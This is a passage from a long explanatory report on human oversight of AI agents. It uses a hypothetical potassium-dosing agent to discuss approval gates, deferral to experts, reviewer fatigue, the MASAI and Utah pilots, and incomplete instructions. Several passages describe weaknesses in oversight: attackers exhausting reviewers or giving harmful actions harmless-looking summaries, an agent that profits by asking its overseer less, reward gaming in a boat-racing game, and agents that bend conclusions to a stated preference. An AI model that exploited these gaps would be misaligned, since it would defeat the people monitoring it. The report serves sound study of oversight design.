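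The formula also treats the reviewer's mistakes as independent of the executor's. If someone put the wrong name on the blood sample, the record shows 2.8 and both the executor and the doctor will agree to give potassium. Li and colleagues prove more generally that when a correct run and a faulty one leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the record can't tell them apart, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. A doctor who reviews only the chart therefore has a catch rate of zero for that error, and taking a second blood sample would help more than adding a second reviewer. Errors can also correlate across patients. One bad dosing rule in an executor that serves a whole hospital would produce many wrong doses in a night, and an average loss per action doesn't show that risk.

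The value of *r* is also easy to overestimate, because people can undo only harm they notice and have the means to reverse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) found that trying changes out before release worked well for behaviour the operator could see. The clearest failures were in backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery, which are needed to reverse mistakes. This was a single case, and the operator had helped create both the system and its checks. Still, it is a reason to test restoring a backup before relying on it.

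The formula also omits the limits of a reviewer's attention. It values each approval step separately, but a doctor asked for a hundred approvals a night is likely to read the hundredth less carefully than the first. Reviewers are least likely to catch the errors that attackers design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers exploiting reviewers' limited attention by wearing them out with requests or by giving harmful actions harmless-looking summaries.

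The formula also omits accountability. Under it, a hospital should remove the doctor whenever *V* is negative, even if nobody would then answer to an injured patient. Bara requires a named person to own every AI output, however much freedom the AI has, on the grounds that nobody has enough incentive to keep checking when responsibility belongs to a process. The owner need not inspect each output, so a hospital could meet this requirement without an approval step.

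### Where organisations put their gates

Nuclear operators can decide in advance where an automated procedure must stop for approval. IEEE 1786, an engineering guide to computerised procedures in nuclear control rooms, distinguishes systems that only display a procedure, systems that also fetch plant data and evaluate each step's conditions, and systems that can carry out steps on the operator's command. The last kind can run a sequence of steps by itself until it reaches a hold point, where it waits for the operator's approval to continue. The procedure's writers choose the hold points beforehand, when they have time to think. In the potassium procedure, the hold point would come just before the pump starts.

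Companies that sell AI agents take a similar approach. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers two kinds of pause. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, control returns to the user, who can change the action's details or supply missing information before it runs. The second kind would suit step 4, since a doctor who can only say yes or no must reject an otherwise good dose over one wrong figure, which delays the patient's treatment. Microsoft has argued to American standards officials that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, which saves on *k* and spares the reviewers' attention.

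Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior software practitioners in March and April 2026, six of them in safety-critical or regulated fields. Several safety-critical organisations let AI only complete code inside components that people have defined. A bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system. A consultant on underwater robots for energy companies described clients who wanted an operator to press one button and have the vehicle do the rest. The consultant responded by dividing that vision into about 250 parts and taking each one seriously. Engineers once extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without first repeating the controlled tests, and it went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency cut-out. The consultant wants people in the loop at the start and would gradually take them out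 as confidence grows.

That approach depends on being able to collect evidence. An architect of driver-assistance systems told the researchers that the target in that field is 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, and that the industry lacks the methods to show it has met such a target. That rate is equivalent to one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous driving. Only a large fleet could drive that many hours, and it would do so on public roads. The interviews show how these organisations describe their practice, but they give no accident rates for comparing one arrangement with another.

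A Utah pilot is gradually reducing physicians' review of initial acne prescriptions issued by an AI system. The company Nolla Health launched it in September 2026, and it is due to end in October 2027. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a sample once a week. Prior approval can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. Daily review may still catch one before it does much harm, but the weekly sample mostly protects later patients.

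The company has kept the stakes low in other ways. The system treats only adults, excludes severe acne, offers creams and gels but no tablets, and chooses from treatment plans that people approved beforehand. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it, so both *L* and 1 − *r* are small. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service's price starts at $4.99 a month, which can't pay for much checking by a physician.

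If a physician finds no errors in 100 independent prescriptions, the system's true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A system that is wrong once in 100 times would get through the first stage without an error more than a third of the time. Five hundred prescriptions without an error would lower the upper limit to 0.6%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but they may have disagreed in nearly one case in 25, and two clinicians who agree can both be wrong. This may be enough evidence to let the system prescribe acne cream alone, but the same number of cases would be very little evidence that it could safely prescribe intravenous potassium.

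The state's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. The first safeguard works only if the system recognises such cases. In May Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that such designs make human review episodic rather than continuous.

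### Should high-risk decisions stay with people?

Utah's design assumes that a machine can earn its authority, but much of the writing on meaningful human control rejects that assumption for the most serious decisions. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and its use soon spread from the debate on autonomous weapons to AI in general. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose granting authority according to risk. AI could handle routine tasks such as data entry without supervision, and could propose decisions on moderate-risk matters under supervision. In high-risk operations such as robotic surgery, it could only assist, and a person would have to make the final decision. They would also require the person's decision to take effect, so a diagnostic tool that ignored a doctor's correction would not meet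 this requirement.

They argue mainly that if people give up control entirely, nobody is clearly responsible for the result. But the philosophical account that they and others draw on requires less than they do. Li and colleagues summarise the two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone involved in its design or use who understands it and its consequences. A hospital committee that wrote the dosing rule, knew the system's limits and could withdraw the system might satisfy both conditions even if nobody approved each dose.

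Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy, and overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it. The main exception is the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the Act's 2024 text, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

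An opposing view is that whoever makes fewer harmful errors should decide. Li and colleagues insist on human authority over goals, but they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that supports this view. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Li and colleagues add that people who check AI output sometimes miss its errors and sometimes change right answers into wrong ones. If the executor sets doses better than doctors do, requiring a doctor's approval could harm patients. It could also be unfair to the doctor, because a doctor without the time, information or power to intervene may be blamed for a result they couldn't control.

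An average over 106 experiments isn't enough to decide what to do about potassium. The performance view depends on an error rate, which is hardest to obtain for rare, irreversible mistakes. The argument for letting performance decide is strong when mistakes are frequent enough to count and easy enough to correct, as with acne cream. But a single mistake with potassium can stop a heart, and a hospital would need thousands of supervised doses before it could trust the measured error rate. Even on the performance view, a person would have to keep approving doses for a long time.

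Bara's scheme combines the two views in one table. A team rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can verify it, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on such tasks. An AI with a good record gains autonomy slowly, after at least three, five and then eight working cycles at successive levels. One critical error removes that autonomy immediately, and any team member can trigger the demotion. For high-consequence tasks, the table always requires full human review before delivery, regardless of the AI's record. It also bars unproven AI from these tasks, although the AI can build a record only by doing the task at a lower level of autonomy. As written, the scheme would never let a potassium executor begin. Utah's first stage shows how to avoid this problem, since the system proposes, a physician approves, and each approval yields evidence about the system. Bara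 has not tested the scheme in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates.

### What people would keep for themselves

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of everyday tasks they would hand to a system that could do them completely. Each person rated nine tasks from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health. Participants chose complete delegation in only 15% of all answers, and none in 16%.

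Trust in the AI was strongly associated with wanting to delegate more. Respondents also tended to want to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared a less fulfilling life. Their ratings of how much a task affected their own long-term well-being, or that of people they cared about, did not predict what they would delegate after adjusting for the other factors. One of those factors was the area of life, which probably accounts for some of the difference in stakes. Even so, which tasks people want to keep seems to be related to familiarity and enjoyment at least as much as to how critical the tasks are, so a hospital shouldn't treat its patients' preferences as a measure of risk.

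Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they make the final decision. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In the written comments, about two-thirds asked the AI to help or work alongside them, but fewer than 9% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have assumed that it would need their approval.

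Software developers have more experience handing work to agents. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyses written answers from 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI. The paper distinguishes AI work that the developer must approve from work the developer can only veto. Most developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were least willing to give up design, work with other people, and the tasks they identified with.

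Feeling accountable for a task made developers less likely to let AI act on it at all, and identifying with a task made them less likely to let AI decide. When a task was mentally demanding, developers were more willing to let AI decide while they kept only a veto. That is understandable when someone has too much to do, but these may also be the tasks on which a tired developer is least able to judge when to use the veto.

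## Handing over individual cases when the machine is unsure

An approval step before the pump starts sends every dose to the doctor, including the many that the machine would have got right. *Deferral* sends only some of them, using a fixed rule that passes a case from the machine to a person, or the other way round, depending on who is likely to handle it better. This saves the doctor's attention, but someone has to estimate how likely the machine is to be wrong in each case.

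The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and considered letting a machine decline to read a doubtful character. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and *c* for declining. If the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so the machine should decline when 1 − *p* is at least *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same condition in general form, with the machine declining when the highest probability is no more than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of a 0.2 penalty for declining, where the machine must be more than 80% sure to answer and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

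The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that letting a machine decline cases is pointless if the penalty for declining is so high that always answering would be better. With two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a right answer carries none, the machine should therefore never decline when the penalty for declining is above 0.5.

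### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule puts one fixed price on declining, regardless of who takes the case. But that person can also be wrong, and more often on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a more general rule, under which the machine hands over a case when:

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

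If asking a person is free and all errors are equally bad, the case goes to the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right. If the person's chance of being right is the same for every case, this reduces to Chow's rule, which hands over a case when the machine's confidence falls below a fixed threshold.

Two hypothetical patients both need potassium. As in the earlier calculation, a wrong dose loses 1,000 units and asking the doctor loses 2. Patient A is a routine case, but Patient B takes an unusual mix of drugs, and the doctor, unlike the executor, can examine her.

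| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Executor's chance of a wrong dose | 1% | 15% |
| Doctor's chance of a wrong dose | 8% | 10% |
| Expected loss if the executor decides | 10 | 150 |
| Expected loss if the doctor decides, with the cost of asking | 82 | 102 |
| Who should decide | Executor | Doctor |

The doctor should decide for patient B despite being less accurate overall, with an average error rate of 9% against the executor's 8%. Splitting the cases this way loses 112 units, compared with 160 if the executor decided every case and 184 if the doctor did.

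Whether the executor should hand over a case depends on the doctor's chance of error as well as its own. If the doctor on duty were exhausted and had a 20% chance of getting patient B wrong, the executor should keep patient B's case, even though its own chance of error is 15%. Chow's rule, with the penalty for handing over fixed at 0.1, would hand the case over whether or not the doctor was exhausted.

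### Learning the rule from past cases

Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so researchers train the rule on past cases. Madras and colleagues introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag use the same set-up but object that the earlier method didn't let the model adapt to the particular expert and needed a separate estimate of the expert's uncertainty.

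Their own method needs three things from each past case: the information the machine would have had, the right answer and the expert's decision. They add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers, so that its output is a set of shares, one for each answer and one for deferring, which add up to 1. The penalty on each training case is:

−log(share on the right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share on deferring)

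The first term rewards the model for giving a larger share to the right answer, and the second rewards it for giving a larger share to deferring, but only on cases the expert got right. Because the shares must add up to 1, a larger share for deferring leaves less for the answers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, when the loss is minimized, the share on deferring is at least as large as the share on the best answer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as that answer.

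Training the model together with the rule for deferring to an expert lets a model with limited capacity focus on cases where the expert is weak. In one example, the cases fall into two groups, and the model can only use a straight line to separate right from wrong answers. The expert is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained by itself, a single line has to suit both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The benefit should shrink as models become more flexible and data more plentiful.

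Data on whether a decision was right are easier to get for diagnosis than for treatment. A biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist was right about a scan. But if a patient received 40 mmol of potassium overnight, the hospital's records show only what happened after that dose, not whether 60 mmol would have been better.

### When the person tires or the queue grows

A rule trained on a person's past decisions assumes the person stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

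Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for the time and the expert's recent performance. They first tested it on labelling photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as real annotators' did. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the ordinary method labelled 90.4% of the images correctly and the new rule labelled 93.8%. For a steadier annotator, the gain was about one point. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' real answers, but the sample was too small to confirm a gain for the steadier annotator.

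Their test on chest X-rays gives weaker evidence about hospitals. They took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists, exaggerated it so that differences between methods would show, and applied it to a simulated expert. The probability that the system ranks a patient with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

In this scheme, the machine takes more cases as the person's performance declines. Mou and colleagues warn that this reduces human oversight if the machine is also wrong, and want experts to still be able to override it. The machine also gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it hands over, so a system that rarely defers can't detect that a doctor's performance has recovered after rest.

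Each case handed over also adds to the person's fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose performance rises, peaks and then declines as cases accumulate. The rule for handing over cases therefore has to account for whether an easy case now will leave the person too tired for a hard one later, while keeping the total number of cases within a set limit. In the paper's tests, this method was more accurate than earlier ones for the same amount of human work. But the people were simulated, and the model did not allow for recovery during a session, such as after a break.

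Handing over a case can also cause delay. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues study a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for expert review, so the penalty for asking includes the delay that each new case causes. If reviewers have an even chance of finishing one case in each period, and each waiting case adds a penalty of 1 unit per period, the paper's formula gives a waiting penalty of 2 units for adding a case to an empty queue and 20 for adding one behind nine others. Patient B's dose was worth handing over as long as the total penalty for asking was below 50 units. With two dozen cases already waiting, that total would be 52, and the executor should set the dose itself, although nothing about the patient has changed.

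That follows from the arithmetic, but a hospital should treat it as a reason to call in another doctor. Other researchers divide cases among several experts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns which experts are good at which cases as it assigns them. It gives each expert a separate workload limit, because under a single overall budget it could send every case to whoever was cheap and good. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who come and go and whose reliability changes. Training such systems can take a lot of experts' time, which *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce by consulting them on fewer training cases.

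### Deferral in breast screening

Google's CoDoC was an early attempt to apply deferral to medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. Unlike Mozannar and Sontag, they did not change the diagnostic model, because regulators or the manufacturer may not allow a hospital to alter it. They trained only a small add-on that uses the model's confidence score to either accept its diagnosis or send the scan to clinicians.

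For each score, the add-on uses past cases to estimate whether the clinicians or the model would do better. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth these estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single range of scores in which to defer to the clinicians. Trying different cut-off scores and keeping the best would be simpler, but with few cancers in the data, many cut-offs look equally good.

Researchers tested CoDoC on archived British scans from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each scan, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred some cases to that process, it raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, but these specificities imply a drop of about 20%.

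On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the machine with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. Deferral helps only if the clinicians and the machine fail on different cases and the score separates those cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports such a difference in a later system for judging liver scarring, where radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early disease.

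All of CoDoC's results are retrospective. The clinicians in the archived data read every scan, including the easy ones, and might perform differently if a machine sent them only the difficult ones.

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI in the care of real patients, though it gave the machine less authority. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

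The machine decided how many radiologists read each scan, but radiologists always decided whether to clear a woman or recall her for further tests. The machine still influenced their decisions. They saw its score while reading, along with marks on suspicious areas for scores of 8 and above, and had instructions to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the alarm was obviously false. They used that exception often, recalling only 189 of the 490 women in this group. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer.

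In an analysis of the first 80,033 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. In the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening.

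Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

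The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any ratio below 1.20, so the trial showed that the AI procedure was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

The trial is much stronger evidence than any simulation, but it can't separate the effect of assigning readers from that of showing them scores and marks. The radiologists were also mostly experienced and worked at a single centre.

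An obvious next step would be to let the machine clear low-risk scans alone. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 in the first analysis, or about one in 5,000. Skipping those scans would remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining readings. MASAI did not test this, because a radiologist read every scan.

### An agent that chooses whether to ask

In MASAI, the hospital set the rule beforehand. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead describes an agent that learns when to ask and a person who learns when to pay attention. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it.

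| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. The model would poorly represent a ward where the nurse can stop the pump at any time.

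They prove that, under two assumptions, if an agent benefits from acting instead of asking at some point, the change can't leave the person worse off. The first assumption is that the two are playing a potential game, in which each party's long-run payoff is the sum of a shared quantity and a private one that its own choices can't affect. If the agent's payoff rises when it stops asking, the shared part must have risen, because the agent's private part can't have changed. The person gains that rise too.

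The person's private part may still change, because it can depend on what the agent does. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that this part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, which means being asked has no separate benefit for the person.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same payoff. The theorem is then nearly trivial, since whatever raises one's payoff raises the other's. The hard part is writing that payoff. Overman and Bayati's version has penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing, and the designer has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. For the potassium executor, the designer would have to include the limits the doctor never mentioned.

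Ask-burden is also doubtful in a hospital. A doctor who regularly answers questions about potassium stays in practice and knows what the pump is doing when something goes wrong. If the agent's payoff leaves out those benefits, the agent could gain by asking less while the doctor ends up worse off.

Overman and Bayati also cover payoffs that only roughly agree. If each party's payoff differs from a common one by at most *κ* per step, the person's loss can't exceed 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. With *γ* at 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. In their first experiment, the penalty was 0.1 for asking once and 50 for an unsafe action, so a small disagreement could in the worst case cause a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action.

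That experiment used a simulated grid with patches of lava, where the pair learned to avoid every patch while intervening on 28% of steps. A second experiment used simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, with no amount specified. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

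A second language model played the person in that experiment, and the simulation made a step safe whenever the agent asked and the second model oversaw, so the catch rate was 100% by construction. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate on points that the designers had marked as risky. The experiment did not test whether a real supervisor would notice the problem.

### How far to trust the machine's confidence

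Every rule here depends on an estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. A machine is *calibrated* if it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates have significant errors.

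An error in the reported confidence matters only if it moves a case across the threshold, but it can then lead to a large loss. Suppose the executor reports 95% confidence in patient B's dose when the true figure is 80%. It goes ahead because the expected loss appears to be 50 units, less than the 102 for asking, but the true expected loss is 200.

One common measure of a language model's confidence is self-consistency, which is how many of its answers agree when it is given the same question several times. Saketos and colleagues note that agreement tends to accompany correct answers but does not guarantee them. Their system therefore starts with no assumption about how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, and learns this from the experts' reviews.

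The system learns only from the cases it hands over. If early reviews wrongly make one level of agreement look reliable, a naive system stops handing over cases at that level and never gets the reviews that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They prove that the losses from learning this way are close to the lowest possible. However, they assume that the experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level stays fixed, so a hospital that installed a new model would have to start the learning again.

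Even an accurate figure for each level of agreement is only an average. The deferral rule in their model uses the level of agreement but not the question. If all five answers agree, the dose might be right 95% of the time overall but much less often for patients with heart disease.

In mammography, a better model doesn't necessarily give better warning of the cancers people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. This is partly because many of these cancers weren't visible on the earlier scan.

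A hospital can check the executor's confidence by sending the doctor a random sample of its high-confidence doses. This works for moderate claims, but confirming a claim of 99.9% would take about 3,000 checks without an error. For potassium, it is safer if part of the rule doesn't depend on the executor's confidence. For example, heart disease, poor kidney function or a reading below 3.0 could each be enough to send the case to the doctor.

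## How a request becomes an exact action, and who fills the gaps

A deferral rule can determine who handles a case only after someone has defined a right answer, and the doctor's one-sentence request doesn't define one. Before the pump can start, someone has to turn "back to normal by morning" into a volume, a rate and a time. This happens in stages, and every stage except the last leaves some details to be decided in the next.

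| Stage | In the potassium case | What is still open | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Potassium back to normal by morning, without endangering the heart | What counts as normal and as morning, and which aim gives way | The doctor, if anyone asks |
| Goal | At least 3.5 mmol per litre at the 8 am blood test, with the heart ahead of the deadline | The route, the size of each order, the timing of tests | The hospital's guideline and the doctor |
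| Plan | Potassium through a vein, one bag at a time, with a test every four hours | Which commands to send, and in what order | The executor |
| Commands | Order the bag, order the test, start the pump | The figures in each command | The executor, within the hospital's limits |
| Parameters | 40 mmol in a litre, at 250 ml an hour from 10 pm | Nothing in the order itself | The nurse can still reject the figures |

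A nurse can check in seconds that this fluid, at 250 ml an hour, delivers the 10 mmol an hour that the trust allows. But an executor aiming for 3.5 and one aiming for 4.5 could both order these same figures, so the nurse can't tell from them how the executor interpreted the request. An executor with the wrong goal can still plan soundly and calculate correctly, and the resulting order looks like any other.

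The last column is only a plausible guess for a ward, but researchers have measurements for computer programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from users who seemed expert in the task, compared with five for novices. More knowledgeable users therefore left more of the later stages to the agent.

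### Sixteen ways to carry out one request

Suppose the executor has decided to give potassium through a vein, starting at 10 pm, at no more than 10 mmol an hour. Four choices remain, each with two options. The options are invented but stay within the trust's limits.

| Open choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as normal | 3.5, the bottom of the range | 4.5, near the middle |
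| What counts as morning | 6 am | 8 am |
| How often to retest | Every hour | Every four hours |
| How to order the potassium | One bag at a time | The whole night's supply at once |

The four choices are independent and each has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible procedures. All of them fit the doctor's words, but the patient may not respond fast enough for any of them to succeed.

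These procedures would lead to quite different treatment overnight. The patient could receive at most 80 mmol of potassium by 6 am, but 100 by 8 am. Hourly testing means up to ten blood samples, while testing every four hours means two. Ordering one bag at a time requires the doctor's consent again at 2 am. The procedure that aims for 4.5 by 8 am, orders everything at once and tests every four hours allows the most potassium with the fewest checks. The doctor might immediately reject it for a patient with heart disease, but the request doesn't exclude it.

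Each further two-way choice doubles the number of procedures, so ten choices would give 1,024. The doctor could rule out most, but not all, of them by writing a longer request.

### Why no instruction is complete

Economists and legal scholars have long studied the same problem in contracts between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to machines. A complete contract would specify what the person doing the work receives for every possible action in every possible situation. People routinely can't write one, even for simple deals. The paper's example is a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

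Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores each outcome for a learning system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps between the reward and the intended goal are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts.

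| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in AI design | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee every situation | Unexpected side effects | The patient has already taken potassium tablets from home |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Engineering takes effort | The doctor has ten other patients and writes one sentence |
| A court couldn't verify some terms | No known method can learn some goals | No single reading shows that the heart is "in danger" |
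| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The doctor means to look at the 2 am blood test |
| A third party will fill the gap | A third party will fill the gap | The hospital's guideline sets the maximum rate |

The last two rows show gaps that people leave on purpose, because a more complete instruction can be a worse one. If the doctor had to fix the whole night's dose at 10 pm, the executor would follow a decision made without the 2 am result.

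Completeness can also do harm when only part of a goal is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who explain that a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because rewarding test scores would draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A hospital that judged its executor by the share of patients back in range by morning might similarly encourage fast infusions, because the laboratory measures potassium exactly but nobody has an equally good measure of the risk to the heart.

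The paper acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a hired worker has their own interests, whereas a machine's goals come from its designer. It argues that the machine and its designer still conflict whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because a machine that does well by one can do badly by the other. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the best action and its reward for every possible input-output pair.

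### What shared norms can settle

People work under incomplete contracts all the time, mostly without trouble. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a worker is paid for each box carried across a room. A vase then appears in the way, and the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. The worker knows that breaking it could lead to docked pay, a bad reputation or embarrassment, so they treat "don't break things" as an implied term of the contract.

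Giving the robot a rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think a machine needs to be able to predict what the community around it would condemn in each case, instead of relying on a fixed list of values.

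Language models have since learned from large amounts of text in which people praise, blame and correct one another, so they can fill in many requirements that a request leaves unstated. A request to a present-day system would hardly need to specify that the treatment must not stop the heart. But shared norms can fill a gap only where people agree, and two good hospital wards might disagree about hourly blood tests.

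In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show how agents fill gaps that norms leave open. They asked two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 figures from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. Given the data and a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the figures and Codex for 78%, but the agents matched almost none exactly. When they also had the original code, they matched essentially all 72. The paper and its supplement had left out four choices about preparing the data, such as how to group levels of education. The agents made these choices in defensible ways that differed from run to run, which changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents.

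People differ just as much. When 73 research teams earlier used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human ones. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The wording of a request can therefore affect how an agent interprets a result, even when its estimates stay nearly the same.

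### Writing for a colleague and for a machine

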